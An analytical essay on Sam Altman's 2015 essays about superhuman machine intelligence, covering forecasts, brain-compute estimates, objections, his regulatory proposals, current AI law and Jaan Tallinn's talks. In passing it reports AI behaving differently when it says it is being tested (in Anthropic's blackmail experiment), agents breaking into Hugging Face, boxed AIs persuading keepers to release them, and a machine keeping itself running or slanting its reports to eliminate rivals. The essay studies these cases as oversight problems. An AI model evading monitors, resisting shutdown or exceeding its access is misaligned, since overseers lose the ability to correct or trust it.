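Taken literally, Altman's explanation supports only a single exponential, because he describes several things that each grow exponentially. It supports a double exponential if the self-improving software also speeds up everyone's work on computers and programs, because its own exponential growth then raises their growth rates. His prediction that progress might "go vertical" fits the last column best. Nothing real becomes infinite, because the system would run out of chips, electricity or useful ideas before that date, and the equation would stop describing it.

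The value of *p* therefore matters a great deal, but Altman offers no evidence about it. A system that is twice as good at research won't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast if the easy ones have already been made. In 2015 nobody had a self-improving system to measure this on.

His practical warning holds even though the mathematics is loose. After five years, all four cases lie between 1.6 and 2, and no measure of machine intelligence is accurate enough to tell them apart. Even a single exponential can take people by surprise. Kurzweil's example is the internet. The public didn't notice when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, but did notice a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million over two years.

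### The brain calculation in the footnote

Altman suggests that readers who want to guess a date think about computing power and algorithms. On computing power, he tells them to assume that a human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the average neuron fires five times a second. He leaves them to work out when a machine will have enough memory and speed to simulate that.

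Each time a neuron fires, it sends a signal through its synapses, so the number of signals per second is

100 trillion synapses × 5 firings a second = 5 × 10^14.

If a computer needs one arithmetic operation for each signal, it has to perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second. By Altman's own numbers, then, fast enough hardware already existed when he wrote. The fastest supercomputer at the time was China's Tianhe-2, which TOP500's *November 2014* (2014) lists at 33.86 petaflop/s, or about 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second. That is 68 times the requirement. Fifty machines on the same list exceeded one petaflop/s, twice the requirement.

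The sum depends on the one-operation assumption, which Carlsmith (2020) examined at length for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. It treats a signal as raising or lowering the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Amodei, whom Altman had thanked above his other readers, suggested this model to Carlsmith and prompted the investigation. He may also have helped with Altman's footnote, but there is no evidence that he did, and others had been making such estimates since at least 1989.

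Carlsmith uses the same method with different numbers. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of only 0.1 to 1 firings a second, partly because firing uses energy. He cites one estimate that an average of 1.8 firings a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Altman's figure of five firings a second is probably too high, but his synapse count is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so the errors partly cancel. After allowing for learning and for more complicated behavior inside neurons, Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match what the brain can do. He thinks 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and Tianhe-2 could perform 34 times that many.

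Carlsmith asks how much computing power a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, while Altman asks for a machine that could *simulate* the brain, which may take far more. Researchers who had worked on brain simulations put the requirement at 10^18 operations a second or above, and Tianhe-2 was about 30 times too slow for that. One researcher, Eugene Izhikevich, also lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. But SMI doesn't have to copy a brain, so Carlsmith's smaller figure is more relevant to Altman's purpose.

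If the hardware was already sufficient, SMI was missing in 2015 because nobody knew how to write or train the software. Extending a graph of computer speeds would then be little help in predicting when it would arrive, and Altman's "decades" must depend on the algorithms, about which he had the least evidence. Sufficient hardware also makes a sudden arrival easier to imagine, because a researcher who found the missing algorithm would not have to wait for a faster computer, and other people could soon run it on machines they already owned. By 2020, five graphics chips at about $10,000 each could supply the 5 × 10^14 operations a second in Altman's calculation.

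But running a trained system takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. If a program could learn as efficiently as a person, thirty years of experience at 5 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 5 × 10^23 operations, which Tianhe-2 could have performed in about five months. No known program learned nearly that efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later trained on about five million games of Go, far more than any human could play in a lifetime.

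### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known case for leaving the problem alone. He had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google, and in early 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, where Amodei also worked. *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015), an interview with Ng, is dated 27 February, two days after Altman's part 1, and neither man mentions the other.

In the interview, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might have colonized Mars and be dying from its pollution. That would be terrible, but he thought nobody could do anything productive about it today. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but said he didn't know. He worried more about machines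 taking people's jobs.

Ng also made a technical argument, based on machine translation. Computers that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the two languages, more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. He concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He did think computers would become creative some day, though that might also take hundreds of years.

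Ng and Altman nearly agree on the state of the technology. Both think an important learning algorithm is missing. Altman would reply that nobody should talk of centuries, because nobody can tell when a researcher will find it. Ng's interviewer asked him whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, and noticed that he never answered.

The comparison with Mars also leaves out Altman's greatest fear about the timing, that people may not get a second attempt if SMI arrives quickly and resists correction. They would therefore have to do the work beforehand. A Mars colony would fill up slowly, and its people could track their numbers and still act after it became crowded.

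But Ng is more convincing when he says early work may be useless. Engineers who know nothing about a machine's design can't do much to make it safe, and Altman admits in part 2 that nobody knows how to implement the safeguards he wants. His answer is to start the research now because it will take a long time. LeCun took a position between them. According to the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), he thought that human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it.

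### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had made a more detailed argument in 2011. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves were answering Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI to bring about a "singularity", a period of extremely rapid change, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045.

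His main reason was what he and Greaves called the *complexity brake*. In a passage that the economist Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped every structure in a brain for its own job, so understanding one circuit may not help much with the next. Kling thought the complexity brake also slows cancer research and macroeconomics.

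Duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that Allen and Greaves compared it to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, where you would also need to know how the parts work together. The roundworm *C. elegans* supports their point. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, according to Carlsmith.

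Cannon (2011) objected within days, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that scanning technology lets people model systems they don't understand. The worm fits his argument poorly, since the map alone has not been enough to model it.

Altman would reply by pointing to the third route, building a mind from scratch. If intelligence comes from a few algorithms and a lot of computing power, the brain's complexity is mostly irrelevant, much as feathers were to aircraft designers. Allen thought that the brake would slow AI research too. In terms of the growth equation, he bet that *p* is below 1, while Altman worried that it might be above 1. AI Impacts published its assessment a week or so after Altman's part 2 and found that Allen had not given enough support to settle the question. Saying that progress is slow and the goal is distant doesn't show that people will miss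 a particular date unless someone measures both the speed and the distance.

Even if Allen's conclusion is correct, it does little to weaken Altman's. A machine that arrives in 2050 is still "decades away" from 2015, and Altman thought people had a lot to do before it arrived.

### How the technical expectations turned out

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn mostly without supervision, which Altman had named as the weaker area. Developers give a model enormous amounts of ordinary text and train it to predict the next word. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the answer. Developers then refine the model with human feedback and reinforcement learning, one of the two methods that had already impressed Altman. His footnote looks very good in hindsight, although he was passing on what researchers had told him. Ng saw the same gap, observing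 in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which relies on labeled examples.

Ng was right that computers learned much less efficiently than people, and they still do. Language models are trained on vastly more text than any human could read. But he was wrong to take this as a sign that machine intelligence was far off, because developers found that they could compensate for inefficient learning with more data and computing power. Allen's brake on brain science may be real, but the developers of language models succeeded without a detailed understanding of the brain.

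It is less clear whether the idea of a single algorithm has held up. Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age* quotes a later essay in which Altman claimed that humanity had discovered an algorithm able to "learn any distribution of data". One general learning method has produced systems that can translate, program and converse, but nobody has shown that the brain uses the same method or that the method is enough for SMI.

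Measurements of progress now also allow a rough test of the double exponential. METR estimates the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected some recent values downward by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute, which used a stricter success rate, estimated a doubling time of just over four months.

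So the growth rate has risen, which a single exponential can't explain. But a double exponential needs a rate that keeps rising. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that progress sped up in 2024 and has since continued at a roughly constant pace. METR can't settle the question with its present tasks, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the best systems have reached that level.

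Forecasters still disagree by decades. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), reported a median date of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, both assuming that general AI arrives this century. Its definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. LeCun still denies that language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence.

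Metaculus forecasts general AI less than eighteen years after Altman's essays, which would make "decades away" slightly too long. The institute's experts expect it to take about 35 years, which would make him correct. Both dates fall within the ten to a hundred years that he declined to narrow down, but most forecasts would fall within a range that wide.

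## What the second essay asked governments to do

In part 2, Altman asked governments to regulate SMI straight away, although he expected it to take decades to develop. If nobody can say how far off it is, governments can't safely wait for it to come closer. He worried that people might misuse machine intelligence, for example to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, or that SMI might act unpredictably once someone developed it, which he called the "accident" case. He expected the first serious dangers to involve people and machines working together.

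### Finding and watching the developers

Altman first proposes a framework for observing progress. He wants governments to look worldwide for groups that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. He also wants them to require companies working on SMI to show regulators periodically what their systems can do.

The worldwide search would be much harder than the company visits. Altman doesn't say how to detect a secret group. A trading firm with a powerful machine might make unexplained profits, but so might a lucky or dishonest one. Because very few groups would be building SMI at any time, even an accurate test would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose an agency watches 10,000 groups with large computers, and one of them is training SMI. A test that detects a real project 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about 100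 innocent groups along with the one training SMI. The agency would then have to inspect them all, including those in countries that refuse to let it in. Altman thinks every government should enact similar regulations, but he proposes no treaty or international inspectors.

A regulator can at least find the companies that are already known. Altman would let them keep their methods private, which protects trade secrets and makes them more likely to cooperate. It also limits what the regulator can learn, since a demonstration only shows what a system did on one occasion, while people were watching. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude misbehaved far less often in runs where it stated that it was being tested.

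A periodic check can also come too late. If a system's ability doubled every month, a company could show a regulator a harmless system in January and have one eight times as capable in April. Anyone who thinks, as Altman did, that progress might suddenly "go vertical" should want something closer to continuous monitoring.

Altman remarks in passing that governments will probably put more resources into SMI than any private company could, once they take it seriously. A government would then be both a regulator and a developer, and he doesn't say who would inspect the government's own work.

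### Safeguards during development

The second proposal would require safeguards to reduce the risk of an accident. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", which Altman leaves undefined, a government might allow development only on airgapped computers, which have no network connection. It might also require a person to step in before software could begin each new round of self-improvement, and third parties to review parts of the code.

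An airgap would have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since they needed a network to reach Hugging Face. An airgap would also cut off customers, so a company would give up most of its income from a machine once the machine passed the checkpoint.

The approval rule addresses the fear that a machine might improve itself faster than people can react. Whether it works depends on how much time people have to review each change. If software proposed 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day, a reviewer would have about 29 seconds for each and would soon approve them unread. Reviewing one large change a week would be more meaningful, but the reviewer might still not understand a change that a more intelligent machine had designed.

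Code review works best for conventional programs, where a reviewer can often find the line that causes a fault. A neural network's behavior depends mostly on millions or billions of numbers set during training, so reviewers could approve every line of the training code and still not know what the trained system would do.

Altman was "not very optimistic" that any of this would work for anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He referred to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a machine that can act only through conversation tries to persuade its keeper to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, tried this with volunteers in 2002, playing the machine over text chat, and his first two opponents both let him out. He kept the conversations secret, and the opponents knew it was a game, so the results are weak evidence about how real guards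 would behave. They do show that deciding beforehand to refuse isn't always enough.

The safeguards would need a huge amount of research, which Altman thought was "almost entirely separate" from ordinary work on machine intelligence. He was only partly right. In 2017 Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior is better. Developers later used such methods to turn language models into useful products, so work on controlling AI also helped make it more capable and more popular.

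### Three rules for the first SMI

The third proposal applies to the machine itself. Altman wants regulation to give the first SMI these operating rules:

- (a) It can't cause any direct or indirect harm to humanity.
- (b) It should detect other SMI that people are developing, but take no action beyond detection.
- (c) Apart from what rule (b) requires, it should have no effect on the world.

He admits that nobody knows how to implement them. They run into trouble even on the assumption that somebody does.

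Rule (b) makes sense as a limit on what the first SMI might do with its lead. A machine far ahead of its rivals could sabotage every other project, and afterward nobody would be strong enough to restrain it. Altman wants the machine to watch for other projects without taking control. That rules out the hope he had expressed in *The Software Revolution* that a good AI might stop a bad one.

#### The conflict with Asimov's law

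Altman equates rule (a) with the "zeroeth law" of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov's robots at first obeyed three laws. The first forbade them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The zeroeth law, which Asimov added later and placed above the other three, forbids a robot to harm humanity "or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm".

Altman's wording leaves out Asimov's ban on allowing harm through inaction, which matters if the first SMI detects a second one that is about to kill everyone. Asimov's law would require the first SMI to intervene, but rule (b) forbids that. Altman doesn't rank his rules as Asimov did, so they don't settle which one the machine should follow.

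If Asimov's law comes first, the machine is humanity's guardian and may do whatever it judges necessary. In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot lets the Earth slowly become radioactive because it judges that humanity will do better if people have to settle other planets. If rule (a) instead only forbids causing harm, as Altman's wording suggests, the rules are consistent, but the first SMI must stand by while the second kills everyone.

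#### Whether a report counts as an effect

Rule (b) does not require the machine to inform anyone. A machine that found a rival and told no one would obey all three rules but be useless. Altman presumably meant it to raise an alarm, which would be an effect on the world.

The machine's reports could have an enormous effect. If it told the US government that a foreign laboratory was weeks away from SMI, the government might bomb the laboratory. The machine would influence that decision by choosing whom to tell, when to tell them and how certain to sound. To get rid of its rivals, it could invent a danger and let people destroy them, while taking no further action itself. Designers could reduce this influence by restricting its reports to a location and a probability, sent to several governments at once. They still couldn't check the reports easily, because they would have built the machine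 to notice what they had missed.

Detection also has effects, because a laboratory that hides its work won't answer questions about it, and the machine might have to read private messages or break into computers to detect it. The machine would need information from outside, which is hard to reconcile with the airgap in the second proposal unless people carried the data in by hand.

The exception in rule (c) makes this worse, because it permits whatever rule (b) requires. The machine can't detect rivals while switched off, so, like the robot that fetches coffee, it has a reason to stay on, and the exception could permit it to do so. More computers and sensors would also help it detect rivals, and it could never be completely sure that it had found them all. Bostrom's paperclip machine keeps counting because of the same kind of uncertainty. The phrase "no action beyond detection" may be meant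 to prevent this, but it doesn't specify which actions count as detection. None of the three rules requires corrigibility, though it would be more useful to the machine's makers than any of them.

#### What "no effect" could mean

Every running computer uses electricity and gives off heat, so "no effect" has to mean an effect below some limit. Designers must choose what to compare the world with before they can set that limit.

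*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses this problem. Let *s*₀ be the state of the world when the machine starts and *s* the current state. Designers could penalize the machine in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*, *s*₀), but this would give it a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. A better penalty is *d*(*s*, *s*′), where *s*′ is the state the world would have reached if the machine had done nothing. This removes that reason, but designers would have to estimate *s*′ and decide which differences matter, since moving a vase one inch and preventing a war would both count as differences.

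An accurate alarm would incur a large second penalty, because the world with the warning would differ greatly from the world without it. The designers would have to exempt the alarm, and would then again have to decide how much influence to allow it.

#### The danger from the second SMI

The first SMI protects people only if they can act on its warning. Suppose a rival project will be beyond anyone's control two weeks after the machine detects it. If governments need two months to check the warning and agree on a response, they will be too late. If the rival develops over five years, they have a good chance of responding in time. Rule (b) is therefore least useful when progress is fast, which is when Altman most fears losing control.

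The rules also apply only to the first SMI. Its owner can't use it to cure a disease or design a better battery, because either would affect the world. The owner of the second SMI has no such restriction and knows that the first will watch without interfering, so a company would prefer to come second. Altman also never defined SMI, so a company could deny that its machine was one.

The third proposal works better as a temporary arrangement. People could keep the first machine almost idle while they decided what to do with it, and the long-term framework in Altman's fifth proposal would eventually replace the rules. Altman doesn't say he intended this, and people would still be exposed if a second machine arrived in the meantime.

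### Money for the careful, and a plan for later

Altman's fourth proposal is to give lots of research funding to groups that comply with the rules, especially those doing safety research. He wanted regulation to speed up "the good guys", and this is the only proposal that would clearly do so.

He also expected funders to do much of the enforcement, since most venture firms and large technology companies don't want to break major laws. Suppose the rules cost a laboratory $20 million a year. A $5 million grant wouldn't persuade it to obey them, but the threat of losing $100 million from its investors might. Grants matter more for safety research that no investor would pay for.

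Fifth, Altman wants a long-term framework for "a safe and happy future" with SMI. The most optimistic version he can think of is some kind of merger between people and machines. He also mentions that people might upload their minds and live forever in computers, or that SMI might become a descendant of humanity. A person who merges with a machine may still be around afterward, but a machine descendant could thrive in a future without people. Altman says nobody has to work this out today, and he doesn't propose a way to decide it.

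### The new agency and the SILEX precedent

Altman wanted a new agency to do the regulating because the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community" in the previous couple of years. He doesn't explain how, but Dataconomy took him to mean the accusations against the government and its intelligence services. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed in 2013 how the National Security Agency collected data from American technology companies. A new agency would have had no part in that, but it would have been part of the same government, and Altman doesn't say what would stop it from passing companies' secrets to the existing agencies.

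Altman cites a precedent for government intervention in private research. He writes that the government has in some cases classified privately developed knowledge because it carried "mass risk to human life", and that SILEX is perhaps the best-known example.

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a way to enrich uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power stations need between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Uranium-238, the other main isotope, is almost identical chemically, so older methods separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. SILEX uses lasers that excite the gas molecules containing uranium-235 much more than the others, so they can be separated.

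The Australian company Silex Systems began developing the process in 1992, and the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). The company document *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* adds that Australia and the United States signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 and classified the technology in June 2001.

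The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is an exception. According to Secrecy News's *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the Act restricts "all" information about nuclear weapons design and related subjects unless the government has declassified it. In theory, a person who sketched a workable bomb could have to surrender the sketch. Since 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has been able to classify such private information, and they must do so in writing and announce it publicly. The SILEX announcement was the first under this rule.

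The case was rare. Secrecy News first called it unique, but later corrected that claim after a Department of Energy official recalled at least one earlier case, which also involved lasers and isotopes.

SILEX was an apt choice because people expected it to be cheaper than existing methods, so it could weaken the energy barrier to bomb-making that Altman had described in *The Software Revolution*.

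The SILEX case is much less helpful as a legal precedent. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, and Altman names no equivalent law for software. According to Secrecy News, the only other law that let the government impose national security controls on private information was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to patent applications. The owners of SILEX also accepted the decision, so no court tested whether it was constitutional. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but others published the information before the appeal was decided. AI companies might well fight classification, and the research it would have to cover was already public in 2015, in journals and at conferences all over the world.

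None of Altman's five proposals would classify anything. A less famous notice, from 1972, is much closer to his first proposal. In it, the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify the commission once a process had been demonstrated, so that it could advise on classification and reporting, according to Secrecy News. A similar rule for AI would require a laboratory to notify the government when its system reached some agreed ability. The government would then have much less searching to do worldwide, at least among people who obey the law.

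SILEX also shows that a government can keep a technology secret without stopping its owners from selling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* describes plans for commercial plants in North Carolina and Kentucky, and a period when the company with the rights was shutting down its operations. The Kentucky plan survived, and in March 2026 the commission published a draft environmental statement for a $1.76 billion plant there, according to CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the project. CounterPunch complains that the public record of the classification decision is only five sentences long, and the notice does contain five sentences. An agency that kept AI research equally secret would have been asking outsiders to trust it without showing them much, and in 2015 those outsiders had just stopped trusting the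 government.

### Objections in 2015 and after

The first press reports contained little criticism. VentureBeat went through the proposals on the day they appeared, but described rule (b) only as a requirement that the machine be able to sense other systems, leaving out the ban on doing anything about them. Dataconomy mentioned only the rule against harm. Readers of either report would not have learned that Altman wanted the machine to do almost nothing.

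One reader who discussed the essay online thought the safeguards sounded sensible. Another pointed to the argument that regulation gives an advantage to people willing to break the rules, and suggested that AI researchers create their own regulatory bodies and get the government to give them power. Those bodies might write more competent rules than a legislature would, but researchers would also be deciding how strictly to regulate themselves.

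Altman had partly answered the point about rule-breakers. He thought SMI would more likely come from a very capable group with a lot of resources than from "a lone wolf in a garage". Such a group needs investors, and investors prefer to stay within the law. This is reasonable for startups and large companies, but it doesn't apply to a government, which can fund its own project and exempt it from the rules.

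He also considered the objection that regulation would slow the United States down and ensure that someone else built SMI first. He replied that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the American head start and concentration of talent. Whether he was right depends on whether the delay would be shorter than the lead. For example, if careful laboratories would need ten years to build SMI and the rules added 20 percent, they would finish in twelve. A rival that ignored the rules and needed eleven years would beat them by a year, but one that needed fifteen would still finish after them.

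Altman's reply works well for his first proposal, because showing a regulator what a system can do might take days, but not for the others that bind developers. Requiring development on airgapped computers could cause long delays, and requiring the first SMI to have no effect on the world is more than a little bit of regulation. Neither rule would meet his aim of providing protection with "minimal drag on innovation".

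Some people objected to regulating AI this early. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) recommended "permissionless innovation", in which governments let a technology develop and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. This is good advice when people can repair the damage, as with a badly designed app, but nobody could repair it if SMI killed everyone. Still, the standard is a compelling case, and part 1 makes a stronger case that the danger is possible than that it is likely. People who agree that it is possible but doubt that it is likely can reasonably support the less burdensome measures, such as monitoring, and reject the more burdensome ones.

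The vagueness Altman admitted was most harmful where a rule depended on a definition, such as that of a "checkpoint" or of SMI itself. He ended by suggesting that people should be able to agree on a strategy quickly, because their political differences are tiny compared with the difference between humans and SMI, which would effectively be alien. His proposals didn't justify that much hope. Jaan Tallinn was more cautious about politics in his talks during the same months. Altman kept trying in 2015, when he discussed an open letter on regulation with Musk.

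### The law in October 2026

More than eleven years later, several governments have laws that resemble parts of the list. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of 2025. "Frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. Illinois has also passed SB 315.

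| What Altman proposed | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Search for groups that train or use SMI | Partial: developers must report themselves |
| Have companies show regulators what their systems can do | Yes, most fully in the EU |
| Develop only on airgapped computers | None |
| Have a person approve each round of self-improvement | None |
| Third-party code review | Partial: outside evaluation of models |
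| Operating rules for the first SMI | None |
| Funding for groups that comply | Partial: public research money, not a reward for compliance |
| Long-term framework for coexistence | None |
| New agency | In the EU and New York, but not a federal US regulator |

The AI Act comes closest to his first proposal. A company must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, because the law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk". The company must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office, which the EU created for this work, can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for the source code. This goes further than Altman's proposal, because he wanted companies to keep their methods private. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies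 up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These European duties mainly concern models that companies put on the market, whereas the accident Altman feared could happen in a laboratory before a model was sold. California's law deals with this more directly. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, and to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

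Under California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. This threshold is far below a threat to humanity's survival, so a regulator might learn of a dangerous tendency while it is still small. That is more practical than trying to recognize superhuman machine intelligence when it arrives.

Lawmakers have been much less willing to tell developers how to build their systems. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors.

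The closest equivalents to Altman's operating rules are OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how each company's models should behave. The companies write these documents themselves and can change them. Neither document requires a model to watch the world for rivals. Neither requires a model to have no effect on the world, which would leave the companies with nothing to sell.

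At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. It resembles what the online reader had suggested, except that the government has not given the industry's arrangements any legal power.

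Altman did not define his "checkpoint", but Europe now sets one at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26. At its listed speed, Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer when he wrote, would have needed more than nine years to reach the European threshold and more than ninety to reach the Californian one. Regulators can estimate computation before anyone knows what a model can do, so the thresholds are a practical way to find today's largest projects. They would be a poor way to find the breakthrough Altman feared, because a program that learned as efficiently as a person could get thirty years of experience with about a twentieth of the computation that Europe's threshold allows. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

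## Jaan Tallinn's talks of the same months

Jaan Tallinn had been giving a warning much like Altman's for several years before Altman's essays. He is an Estonian programmer who studied physics, wrote computer games for a decade, and then helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet calling service Skype. He describes Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis as Skype's main founders and himself as one of seven people who received founding shares, though reporters often call him the founder. He told the online magazine Edge that he sold his shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005.

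Tallinn came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in 2007 or 2008. They met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a café beside a Californian highway. Yudkowsky argued that powerful AI will not turn out well by default, so people have to work to make sure it does. Tallinn left convinced that the argument was strong enough to take seriously. He later explained that programmers learn to trust logic, so if an argument is precise enough to turn into code, he judges it regardless of who makes it.

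Most influential people disagreed, and Tallinn decided to lend the argument his reputation. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn joked that its main contribution was to answer the question "existential risks? says who?" He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads.

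### Where he spoke

| Date | Occasion |
|---|---|
| About 2012 | Talk at the University of Sydney |
| May 2014 | Panel at MIT for the launch of the Future of Life Institute |
| 2–5 January 2015 | Talk at the institute's conference in Puerto Rico |
| January 2015 | Written answer to Edge's annual question, on machines that think |
| 16 April 2015 | Edge publishes a long conversation with him |

Altman's essays appeared after the last two January entries and before the April one. Tallinn probably recorded the Edge conversation some months before it came out, because in it he expects a research agenda "pretty soon", and the institute published that agenda in January.

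The MIT panel dealt with technology in general and, according to CSER, covered personal genetics as well as AI. The Puerto Rico conference was about AI alone. Galef (2015) reported for the institute in *AI Conference* that the conference brought AI researchers together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising research directions.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists nearly 80 attendees, and Altman is not among them. They include Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who later helped found OpenAI. Altman could have been an unlisted guest, but there is no evidence that he went. Luke Muehlhauser, who read the drafts of Altman's essays, did go, so Altman could easily have heard about the event.

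Altman's complaint about the lack of remedies looks a little unfair, since the guests at the Puerto Rico conference had spent several days discussing remedies two months before part 2 came out. But they were mostly looking for research projects, while he wanted laws.

### Children, programmers and a very fast car

The Future of Life Institute published the full text of Tallinn's Puerto Rico talk. He begins with two questions he asks people before explaining the risks of AI: do you have children, and can you program computers?

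The first question is for people who say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, or that a machine takeover would be a natural step in evolution. Tallinn calls this "ersatz humility" and points out that their own children are part of humanity. Altman made this kind of remark when he wrote that the disappearance of humans might be "the system working as designed". Tallinn's reply shows that hardly anyone who says such things means them, though it doesn't prove that humanity ought to survive.

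The second question matters because programmers know that computers do exactly what people tell them, which is almost never what people wanted. Tallinn's eldest daughter noticed the effect of this when she was one and a half. She would climb onto his chair, slam the keyboard and yell "dammit", as he did. He admits that programming also teaches the misleading lesson that people can always stop a program and debug it.

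Tallinn's example, taken from Russell, is a self-driving car that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible. The passengers would arrive covered in vomit and pursued by police helicopters. Telling the car to obey the speed limit wouldn't help much, because it would still accelerate and brake as hard as it could.

Suppose, for example, that B is 1,000 metres away and the car can speed up or slow down by at most 10 metres per second every second, which is about as much as ordinary tyres allow. With no other limit, the fastest plan is to accelerate for the first half of the trip and brake for the second. The trip takes 20 seconds and the car reaches 360 kilometres an hour.

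Now add a speed limit of 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. At that speed the whole distance would take 50 seconds, and starting and stopping add a little more. If the car speeds up and slows down at *a* metres per second squared, the trip takes

50 + 20/*a* seconds.

| Acceleration and braking, *a* | Time for the trip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 seconds |
| 2 | 60 seconds |
| 4 | 55 seconds |
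| 10 | 52 seconds |

A human driver might choose 1 or 2. The program chooses 10 because it counts the eight seconds saved but not the passengers' discomfort. If an engineer also limits acceleration, the program will save time in some other way, perhaps by passing very close to cyclists.

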